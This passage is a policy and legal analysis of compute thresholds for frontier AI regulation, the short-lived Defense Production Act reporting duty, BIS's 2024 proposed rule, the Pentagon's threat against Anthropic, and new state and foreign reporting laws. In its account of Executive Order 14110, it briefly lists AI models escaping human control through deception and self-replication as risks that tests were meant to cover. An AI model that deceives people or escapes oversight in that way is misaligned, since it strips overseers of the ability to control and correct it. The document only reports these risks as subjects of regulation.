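Ball and Ramakrishnan use spending as the trigger because they want the law to apply to the company rather than to each model. They compare AI with banking, where a change in a firm's conduct can suddenly make a sound product risky, and contrast it with medicines, which don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory. Some of the risks they have in mind aren't tied to any one model, such as a company failing to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies or to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems.

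This approach also avoids having to define a new model. Developers update, merge and extend models continually, so a duty that applies to each new model can lead to disputes over which updates count. Under this plan, a company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and separately before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. The duty can also be broader than the trigger. A law could cover any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations, and then regulate all its frontier work.

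The strongest objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below any spending threshold. Magic's two runs cost about $500,000 and $4 million. The company surely spent much more on research, but runs of that size don't require a billion-dollar budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the point and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They maintain that the largest developers would still need their own rules, which is plausible, but their proposal would then address only part of the problem.

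### Thresholds that move or combine

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its compute thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. They don't think it's obvious which way a threshold should move, because it should rise if models above it turn out to be harmless or if society gets better at defending itself. In the United States, an agency's power to change a threshold is open to legal challenge because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses.

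A threshold that follows the largest training run, like the one Kumar and Manning considered, keeps the number of covered models steady but soon stops covering new models that only match the abilities of earlier ones. If frontier compute grows fivefold each year and the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold, a model trained a year from now to match one at today's threshold will use one-fiftieth of the compute set by the new threshold. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

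If a law applies only when two tests are both met, as in SB 1047, a company can escape it by avoiding either one. Applying the law when either test is met prevents this, but covers more harmless models and small firms. Heim and Koessler avoid the choice by using a first filter and applying the tests in sequence.

### What the defenders' reply can support

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these faults. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and says their purpose is to select models for closer attention. On this view, a threshold only has to determine who must answer questions. If it misses a dangerous model, officials can still learn about the model in other ways and widen the duty. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and less final the requirements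 attached to it should be.

A licensing requirement is burdensome and hard to undo. If it applies only above a compute threshold, it delays harmless models above the threshold while companies can lawfully release dangerous ones below it without approval, so an official who wants to stop such a release needs some other power. A heavier burden also gives developers more reason to stay below the threshold. Few developers would redesign a training run to avoid filing a report, but many might do so to avoid the risk of being refused a license, and distillation gives them a practical way to do it.

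Heim and Koessler allow firmer requirements where the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. That would limit the harm from unnecessary delay, but a high threshold misses more of the cheaper models that come later. A frontier developer could be waiting for its license while a competitor sells an unlicensed distilled model with much the same abilities.

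## The reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

President Biden created the reporting duty in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct, fund and survey industry for the national defense. The duty combined a high compute threshold with a light requirement, close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. Critics disputed from the start whether the statute authorized it. The duty lasted less than fifteen months, and the regulation that would have made it routine never took effect.

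### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models." The same deadline applied to requiring reports from any company, person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

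The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data and worked across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, which was sensible because anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards.

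Besides the general threshold of 10^26 operations, the order set an interim threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. At the rental price used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The threshold was presumably lower because a specialized model needs far less compute than a general one to become good at biology. However, it is unclear how many biological models the order covered. Its definition required a model to be applicable across a wide range of contexts and to have at least tens of billions of parameters. A model that handles only protein sequences is hard to describe as widely applicable, and it may have far fewer parameters.

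The reporting duty covered a computing cluster if its machines stood in a single data center, exchanged data over links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The order did not specify a numerical precision, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on how the owner counts operations. About 100,000 H100 chips reach 10^20 with 16-bit operations, but 50,000 are enough with 8-bit ones. If the owner also counts sparsity, a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the advertised speed, 25,000 are enough. Under the 16-bit count, nobody had to report a cluster of 25,000 chips, although it is large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

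Developers had to report their current and planned training activities and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. Finally, they had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and describe what they had done to make the model safer. Until NIST wrote that guidance, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The section did not require developers to run these tests.

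Cluster owners had to report only the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The same section also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but those rules relied on a different statute.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs industrial surveys and export controls, administered the reporting requirement. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

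Three days later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar." Section 4.2 does not set such a bar, because it has no approval step.

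Much of what outsiders can tell about BIS's questions comes from later complaints by a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). SIIA asked BIS to revise the set of benchmarks BIS collected and its questions about evaluations for dangerous capabilities. It also wanted BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment and more on whether the company had the right protections in place. It warned BIS not to overstate the role of outside evaluators, who in its view usually can't judge whether a model is fit for release. These complaints suggest that BIS was asking for much of the information a licensing authority would need.

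The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the exercise as a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) but gave no findings there. BIS estimated that year that the 10^26 threshold exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use." The answers were therefore probably more about plans and about models below the threshold than about finished models above it.

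### The proposed rule, step by step

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed a permanent system in its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which it published on September 11 with a month for public comment.

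The rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities and nonprofits counted as well as businesses. The definition does not mention subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so a company that trained a model through one might have been able to argue that the rule did not apply.

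Conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered a notice, as did acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. Planning to do either within six months also triggered one. The requirement depended on compute alone, so a developer could not avoid it by arguing that its model would be harmless.

The thresholds in the proposed rule differ from the order's in several ways.

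| | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same, for any one training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of links in a cluster | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No such condition |
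| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |

Requiring faster links and excluding sparsity would have removed some clusters from the reporting duty. Dropping the single-site condition would have added others, since companies can connect several buildings into one system. BIS still did not specify a numerical precision.

BIS also defined training to include both pretraining and later fine-tuning, but did not settle whether the two stages make one run or two. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only if the two stages counted as one run. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of activities that did not count.

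Notices were due by email on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. After receiving one, BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, BIS could demand a new version within 14 days, and repeat the demand until it considered the answer complete. The company would have seven days to answer any request for clarification, but could ask for more time.

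The questions had to address the order's three subjects and a fourth that BIS added, which covered anything else about the safety and reliability of dual-use models, or about activities or risks that concerned national security. BIS listed the fourth subject as one the order required, but section 4.2 contains only three. BIS also reserved the right to ask about other topics.

For seven quarters after its last notice of activity, a company with nothing new to report had to email BIS to affirm that it had no such activity. After that, it could stop until it had something to report. The affirmations would have shown BIS whether a company had stopped frontier AI development or forgotten to file.

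BIS promised to treat all this information as confidential. The U.S. Code bars publishing or disclosing what such surveys collect unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) advised that if a company failed to file, the government could compel it to produce the information and could prosecute it.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected them to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reporting.

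### How the rule would have worked for one training run

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025. In March, a developer decides to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s, starting on May 1. At 40% utilization the run takes about 58 days and ends on June 28.

On April 15, the developer emails BIS a notice that lists the run and anything else above the thresholds that it plans before October 15. BIS has no deadline for sending its questions. If they arrive on April 22, the answers are due on May 22, three weeks into training. In its answers, the developer describes the run, the security around it and its plans for the weights. It has no red-team results for the finished model yet.

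If BIS replies on June 2 that something is missing, the developer has until June 16 to send a new version. If BIS asks for clarification on June 18, the reply is due on June 25, three days before training ends. On July 15 the developer files its next notice, which covers the completed run and any plans up to January 15, 2026. BIS can now ask for test results. If this is the developer's last large run, it must still send seven affirmations, from October 2025 to April 2027.

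BIS could use the answers to ask further questions, brief defense officials, and advise the government to invest in protection against a dangerous ability that the developer had found. Dorsey (2024), another law firm, noted that the information could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI activities, although the rule itself did not restrict anyone's work. BIS could not order the developer to postpone the run, strengthen its security, or keep the model off the market.

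If the developer had made its decision on April 16 instead of in March, its first notice would have been due on July 15, more than two weeks after the run ended. BIS would have received a record of the run but no advance warning. A company could have timed its decision to avoid giving that warning, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, raised this incentive in its comment.

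### What commenters wanted changed

Most of the industry's objections concerned how often to report and how much work reporting would take. CCIA and SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) found from the developers' comments that Anthropic had asked for reports twice a year and more time to respond. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

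Supporters of the rule wanted additional reports in some cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) thought quarterly notices were about right, but wanted a company to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if it decided on a large training run that its last notice had not mentioned. MIRI also wanted BIS to tie the reporting interval to the typical length of a large training run. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, also recommended extra reports for sudden breakthroughs.

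These positions were closer than they look. With a six-month planning horizon, two notices a year would cover every run a company had planned when it filed. An annual notice could miss a run planned for eight months later, which would fall outside the horizon and might be over before the next notice. Prompt notice of changed plans would have been more useful to BIS than two additional routine filings, and would have cost most companies less.

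The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all thought that BIS had underestimated the work. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for 15 companies comes to 333 hours each, or about 83 per quarterly report. This is the minimum average, not the maximum as the Chamber said, because if fewer companies reported, each would have a larger share of the total. The Chamber plausibly argued that engineers, testers, lawyers and sales forecasters would all have to contribute. But even if the work took ten times as long as BIS estimated, 3,300 hours is less than two employees work in a year, and these companies can spend $140 million on chip time for one run. The burden was therefore a weak argument against requiring reports, though a reasonable one for simplifying the form.

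The complaint about security was stronger, because the notices would have been valuable to a foreign intelligence service and BIS proposed to receive them by email. SIIA objected to sending an encrypted file in one email and its password in another, since an intruder in the inbox would get both. It suggested a secure portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers. Industry groups also wanted BIS to state that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

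MIRI accepted that the data was sensitive but did not want secrecy to become a reason for collecting less. It proposed three tiers: training secrets and the location of weights would get the strictest protection, trusted agencies could see test results, and less sensitive information could circulate more freely. IAPS wanted BIS to go further and consider becoming a clearing house that would sort safety information and pass it to those who needed it. Wider sharing would make the reports more useful but also create more places from which they could leak, and BIS had not yet shown that it could protect them even in one place.

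The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) repeated the case for thresholds based on performance. It also raised the concern that open-source models may have many contributors, sometimes in different countries, and that it may be unclear who owns the weights. "Possession" does mean little once anyone can download a copy. But at 10^26 operations, the rule would have applied to companies rich enough to fund a frontier training run, and rarely to informal groups of volunteers.

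The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, made the clearest call to abandon the rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency, that the government was misusing a Korean War statute to impose indefinite reporting, and that the reports would put trade secrets at risk. Bullock found no leading developer that took this position, and thought a lawsuit unlikely because the companies with the best standing to sue had not objected to mandatory reporting in principle. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly, which would have answered much of the foundation's legal complaint.

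### Worker reports and a chip registry

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed the most ambitious additions. Its submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), expressed concern that BIS would know only what companies chose to tell it.

One proposed remedy was a confidential channel through which employees could report national security risks directly to BIS. Staff are likely to notice a dangerous ability first, and they may fear retaliation if they raise it inside the company. Chaudhry was concerned about honest disagreement as well as deceit, because two researchers can interpret the same test differently and a company may report the interpretation that suits its plans. IAPS proposed a similar voluntary channel that would also have been open to outsiders. This would have been an inexpensive addition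 to the rule, though BIS would have needed staff who could distinguish serious warnings from workplace disputes.

Chaudhry also wanted companies to report more detail about red-teaming. They would submit raw data and unusual results as well as averages, because a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon once in a thousand attempts could look safe on average. They would also describe the testers anonymously, including their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. Passing a biology test is weak evidence of a model's safety if the people running the test know little biology. Companies would have to report any unforeseen dangerous ability within a week of discovering it.

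The other remedy was a registry that tracked large collections of advanced chips in the United States down to the individual processor. Data centers would report the type and number of their chips, chip-makers would report large sales and the buyers' identities, and covered companies would report chips they resold. Developers would report which hardware they used for each run. BIS could then compare the two sets of records and look for any cluster that was large enough to train a frontier model but whose users had reported nothing. Chaudhry hoped that future chips would help verify their own location and use.

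A registry would have given BIS evidence that did not depend on the developer's honesty. It would also have been a much larger undertaking than the rule, because chip-makers, cloud companies and resellers would have had duties, and the records would have needed updating as chips changed hands. MIRI asked for some of the same information through the questionnaire instead, including each cluster's chip inventory, power use and major customers. It also wanted operators to explain how they would shut a cluster down in an emergency, and cited a fire at a French data center where cutting the electricity took three hours.

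### Revocation and what remained

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that BIS would adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, by signing Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). That ended the instruction to collect reports. The DPA and the older order that delegates its survey power to Commerce stayed in force, so at least one legal route to a new survey remained.

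BIS never finalized the proposed rule, so the quarterly calendar, the affirmations and the new cluster threshold never became binding. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal.

The duty is known to have produced one mandatory survey and one draft regulation. BIS has not published how many companies answered the survey, what they reported or whether any official acted on the answers. Confidentiality is part of the reason, but BIS could have released a count of respondents or a general summary without revealing any company's secrets. It also isn't publicly known whether xAI reported Grok-3, which it released in February 2025 and must have trained largely while the order was still in force.

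## The legal power to demand reports or require a license

The Defense Production Act (DPA) remained in force after Biden's order ended, so a later president could try to require AI reports again without a new law from Congress. Requiring a license would be much harder, because nothing in the Act lets officials refuse a company permission to train a model.

### The three working titles

The U.S. Congress passed *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) in response to the Korean War. Its seven titles gave President Truman economic powers, such as requisitioning property, fixing wages and prices, and controlling consumer credit. According to Neenan and Nicastro's history for lawmakers, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953, and Titles I, III and VII remain.

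Title I lets the president direct production in two ways. Under the priorities power, a company must accept a government order if the president finds it capable of the work, and must fill that order before its others. Under the allocation power, the president can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks the national defense requires. Anyone who willfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

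Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand supplies needed for national defense. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In 2025 the Pentagon used the same title to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A president could perhaps offer an AI developer money on the condition that it better protect its model weights, but the condition would bind only a company that wanted the money.

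Title VII contains the Act's definitions, its expiry date and several powers. One power lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law. The president must first find conditions that may directly threaten the national defense, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Frontier developers might be able to adopt common safety tests this way, though none would have to join. Title VII also contains section 705, which was the legal basis for the AI reporting duty.

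### What section 705 lets officials do

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." Officials can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony. They could therefore send a developer a questionnaire about a planned training run and, on the face of the statute, inspect the data center.

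The section lets officials seek only information that is necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the DPA, including for industry studies of how well the American industrial base can support the national defense. Before they ask, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. This last condition could complicate a new AI survey, because developers now report on safety under other laws and could object to a federal request for the same facts.

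A company gets the confidentiality described earlier by asking for it. An official who willfully breaches it faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to report: a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, since $10,000 rents 25,000 H100 chips for 12 minutes at the price used earlier. Prison is a more serious threat, and so is the government's power to ask a court to enforce a subpoena, because a company that defies the court's order can be held in contempt.

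These provisions let the government demand information from developers, but they don't let it refuse permission to train a model. A company violates section 705 by withholding information and complies by answering fully, even if the answers are alarming. Section 706 lets the government seek an injunction against violations of the Act, but training a model without approval isn't a violation. Section 704 lets the president issue regulations to carry out the Act, but those regulations can't add powers that Congress left out.

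A badly drafted reporting rule could still come close to licensing. Suppose the Commerce Department required a report 60 days before training and banned the training run until an official accepted the report as complete. Section 705 probably authorizes the deadline. The ban would go further, because an official who disliked the project could block it by repeatedly finding the report incomplete. The 2024 draft rule avoided this problem because a developer could keep training while it answered repeated requests.

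Under Title I, the president could in theory stop a training run indirectly, with an allocation order that denies a developer scarce AI chips. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. These findings concern supply, so evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon would not establish them.

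### Is a safety report a study of the industrial base?

The main objection to the reporting duty is that Congress wrote the DPA to secure supplies. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden's disclosure requirements had no connection to boosting production, stockpiling or obtaining goods, and instead used the Act to manage speculative future dangers. Mehra accepts the use of the Act to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, because faster supply was arguably essential to national public health, but criticizes orders about meat-processing plants and baby formula, arguing that shortages in one part of the food industry don't threaten the nation's defense.

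The criticism extends beyond AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense." Grabow focuses mainly on subsidies, which cost taxpayers money and favor particular firms. A survey does neither, but it depends on the same definition.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Pentagon announced a more typical survey, of the kind the critics have in mind. They would question about 500 manufacturers on what holds back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, for defense, according to a release carried by Newsroom America. That survey covers a whole sector's obstacles to supplying the military, whereas Biden's order sought continuing reports from a few companies on the dangers of their own products.

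Defenders of the duty can point to the Act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity." The Act defines homeland security to include reducing the country's vulnerability to terrorism, and critical infrastructure to include cyber-based systems. A model that can find and exploit software flaws, or help a terrorist make a biological weapon, bears on both. Congress also declared in the Act that defense agencies should "continuously assess" the capability of the industrial base, which makes a recurring report easier to defend.

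The history of the Act's definition of "national defense" supports both sides. Mehra traces how the definition expanded from military and atomic energy programs in 1950 to include energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after September 11, 2001. Congress has repeatedly accepted that national defense covers more than weapons. But it made each addition by amending the Act, and it has never added the safety of commercial AI.

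An industry study must assess the industrial base's ability to *support* national defense, so even a very broad definition of national defense doesn't by itself justify a question. Some questions in Biden's order meet this requirement easily. How much computing power American developers have is plainly a matter of industrial capability, and the security of their model weights affects whether the country can keep that capability to itself. Asking whether a model helps novices make weapons is about danger, so the government would have to rely on the link to terrorism. Asking whether a model might deceive its users is harder still to justify, unless the armed forces plan to use it and need to know if it is reliable. A survey that explained the defense purpose of each question would be much safer in court than a general inquiry into AI safety.

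No court appears to have ruled on the AI reporting duty. No leading developer challenged the survey, and President Trump revoked the order before BIS issued a final rule for anyone to contest.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised a far more forceful use of the Act. He met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on February 24 and said that if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, the government could use the DPA to compel it to provide its technology. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts be changed within 180 days to allow "any lawful use."

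The day after the meeting, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which would be "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. Under Title VII the government asks a company what it is doing, so a dispute is about whether officials have a proper purpose for the information. Title I lets the government tell the company what to do, and a dispute is about how far officials can change what the company makes and the terms on which it sells.

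The Pentagon clearly could have used the priorities power to have its orders for Claude filled first on Anthropic's existing terms, as agencies regularly do with other products. Whether it could demand Claude without the contractual limits is less clear. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. The government could argue that it wanted the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its service and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thought that neither argument was decisive, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

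An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would have a weaker legal basis, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could respond that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to say clearly that companies must supply things they don't ordinarily make. Some federal agencies have taken the opposite view. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused because Congress had not granted such authority. However, that case involved a different statute that only fills procedural gaps, while the DPA contains an express power to compel.

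Title I can force a company to supply a model, but a licensing authority needs the power to prevent a model's release. Title I could still give officials indirect influence over a release, because a company that fears a compulsory order, and the criminal penalties for defying it, may agree to requests that no statute would support. Baker observes that having a possible legal power is sometimes enough to get a result through consultation, and Rozenshtein thought that Hegseth needed only a credible threat, not a win in court.

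### Whether the powers are still in force

The Defense Production Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but most of it expires on December 11 unless Congress acts. Such deadlines are fairly normal for the Act, which Congress has reauthorized at least 53 times. It lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived it until January 30, 2026. The annual defense law of December 2025 extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

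The latest extension came in a stopgap spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11. The Senate passed the measure 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers therefore did not lapse in September, and the refinery funding and the 3D-printing survey both came after September 30.

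If Congress misses the December deadline, the president will be unable to issue new Title I orders. Companies will still have to carry out contracts they have already made under the Act, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone. The effect on section 705 is less certain, because its text keeps it in force for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but the Congressional Research Service doesn't list it among the sections exempt from expiry. A court would probably apply the two-year period, since that wording would otherwise have no effect. Congress could also backdate a renewal, as it did in 1991 to cover a lapse of almost ten months.

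The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would renew the DPA for longer, until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. In June, Representative Warren Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill. As of August, the Act still had no companion bill in the Senate.

The bill would let the president use the priorities power only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Carrying out a threat like Hegseth's would then have required one of these. The bill would keep the information power but raise the maximum fine for refusing to report to $100,000 and ban using the power to collect sensitive personal information. It would also add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which would strengthen the case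 for asking about biological risks. A new subcommittee would study emerging technologies, potentially including AI, but the Congressional Research Service mentions no new reporting duty for developers.

### Constitutional limits on demanding reports

Even a clear statute must comply with the Constitution, though a reporting duty is easier to defend. In 1950 the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring the Morton Salt Company to file reports. The Court held that such a demand is lawful under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, if it falls within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks reasonably relevant information. Questions about a training run above a stated compute threshold should pass this test. A request for "any other" information about AI risk is more open to challenge as too indefinite. Physical inspections need more care, because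 the Court has generally required a warrant when a business refuses to let inspectors in.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most tolerant of requirements that a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own products, a standard the Supreme Court set in a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising. The amount of compute used in training and the results of a defined test are factual, while an opinion on whether a model is safe for society is much less so.

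In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar material. The reports went to the state, but the court treated them as forcing companies to take positions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same argument against a duty to explain its policies on political bias, but the argument would be weaker against a requirement to report confidentially who can access its model weights.

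### Licenses, prior restraint and code

A license raises a more serious problem if it controls speech. Courts call an official veto before publication a prior restraint, and they apply a strong presumption against it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In a 1965 case about Maryland's licensing of films, the Court ruled that the censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and bear the burden of proof. National security can sometimes outweigh the presumption. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

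It is unsettled whether free speech protections cover an AI model. Federal appeals courts have accepted that source code can be speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 1999 one panel held that encryption code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision for rehearing, and the government loosened the rules before a new ruling. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the law targeted what the program did when run, which the government has more freedom to regulate.

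The DVD reasoning seems to fit model weights better. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument, and a dangerous model raises concern because of what it can do. But researchers publish weights partly so that others can study them, and a developer's choices in training determine which views its model expresses. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), though several justices doubted how far the principle extends. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

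A license's vulnerability to a free-speech challenge depends heavily on the point at which it applies. A license to run a very large training cluster regulates an industrial activity and affects speech indirectly. A license to publish weights looks much more like a restraint on publication, and a license that depended on the political content of a model's answers would be the most likely to be struck down. A licensing scheme would be safest if officials could refuse a license only because of measurable capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and if the developer could get a prompt decision from a court.

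### How clearly Congress must speak

An agency also needs authority from Congress, and courts have become less willing to find that authority in a statute. They no longer defer to agencies on unclear statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect clear authorization when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over electricity generation. Rozenshtein adds that the Court used it more recently against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which suggests that the doctrine can restrain presidents as well as agencies.

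The size of the claimed power matters under the major questions doctrine, and licensing requires a much larger power than reporting. The 2024 rule would have required only some staff time from a few rich companies, under a section that expressly mentions reports. A court could still find that the subject fell outside the DPA, but it would struggle to call the burden a major question. A president who used the same section to require licenses would be claiming the power to stop every leading developer's next model, and so to control the direction of an industry, under a statute that has no language about permission. Export controls let officials refuse licenses, but they rest on a different statute and cover transfers to foreigners rather than training or release within the United States.

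Congress has written such powers before. Its 2011 amendment on suspending food factories' registrations specifies the grounds for suspension and provides for hearings. A federal licensing law for frontier AI developers would need at least as much detail on both, and would also have to define who must apply and set a deadline for deciding applications.

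## Reporting and registration duties now in law

Three statutes now require frontier developers to provide much of what the Commerce Department once asked for by survey, and a fourth will do so starting January 1, 2027. None of the four requires a license. New York's is closest to a licensing law in form, because a large developer must file a statement before it operates there. The European Union's has the strongest consequences, because officials can press a company to take a model off the market.

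| | European Union: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Main filing | Notice within two weeks | Published safety framework, summaries of internal-use risk | The developer's identity and owners, before it operates | Results of risk management |
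| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | Left to ministry notices |
| Who reads them | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Strongest official step | Request a recall, backed by a fine | Sue for a penalty | Seek or impose a penalty | Order the company to stop or correct a violation |
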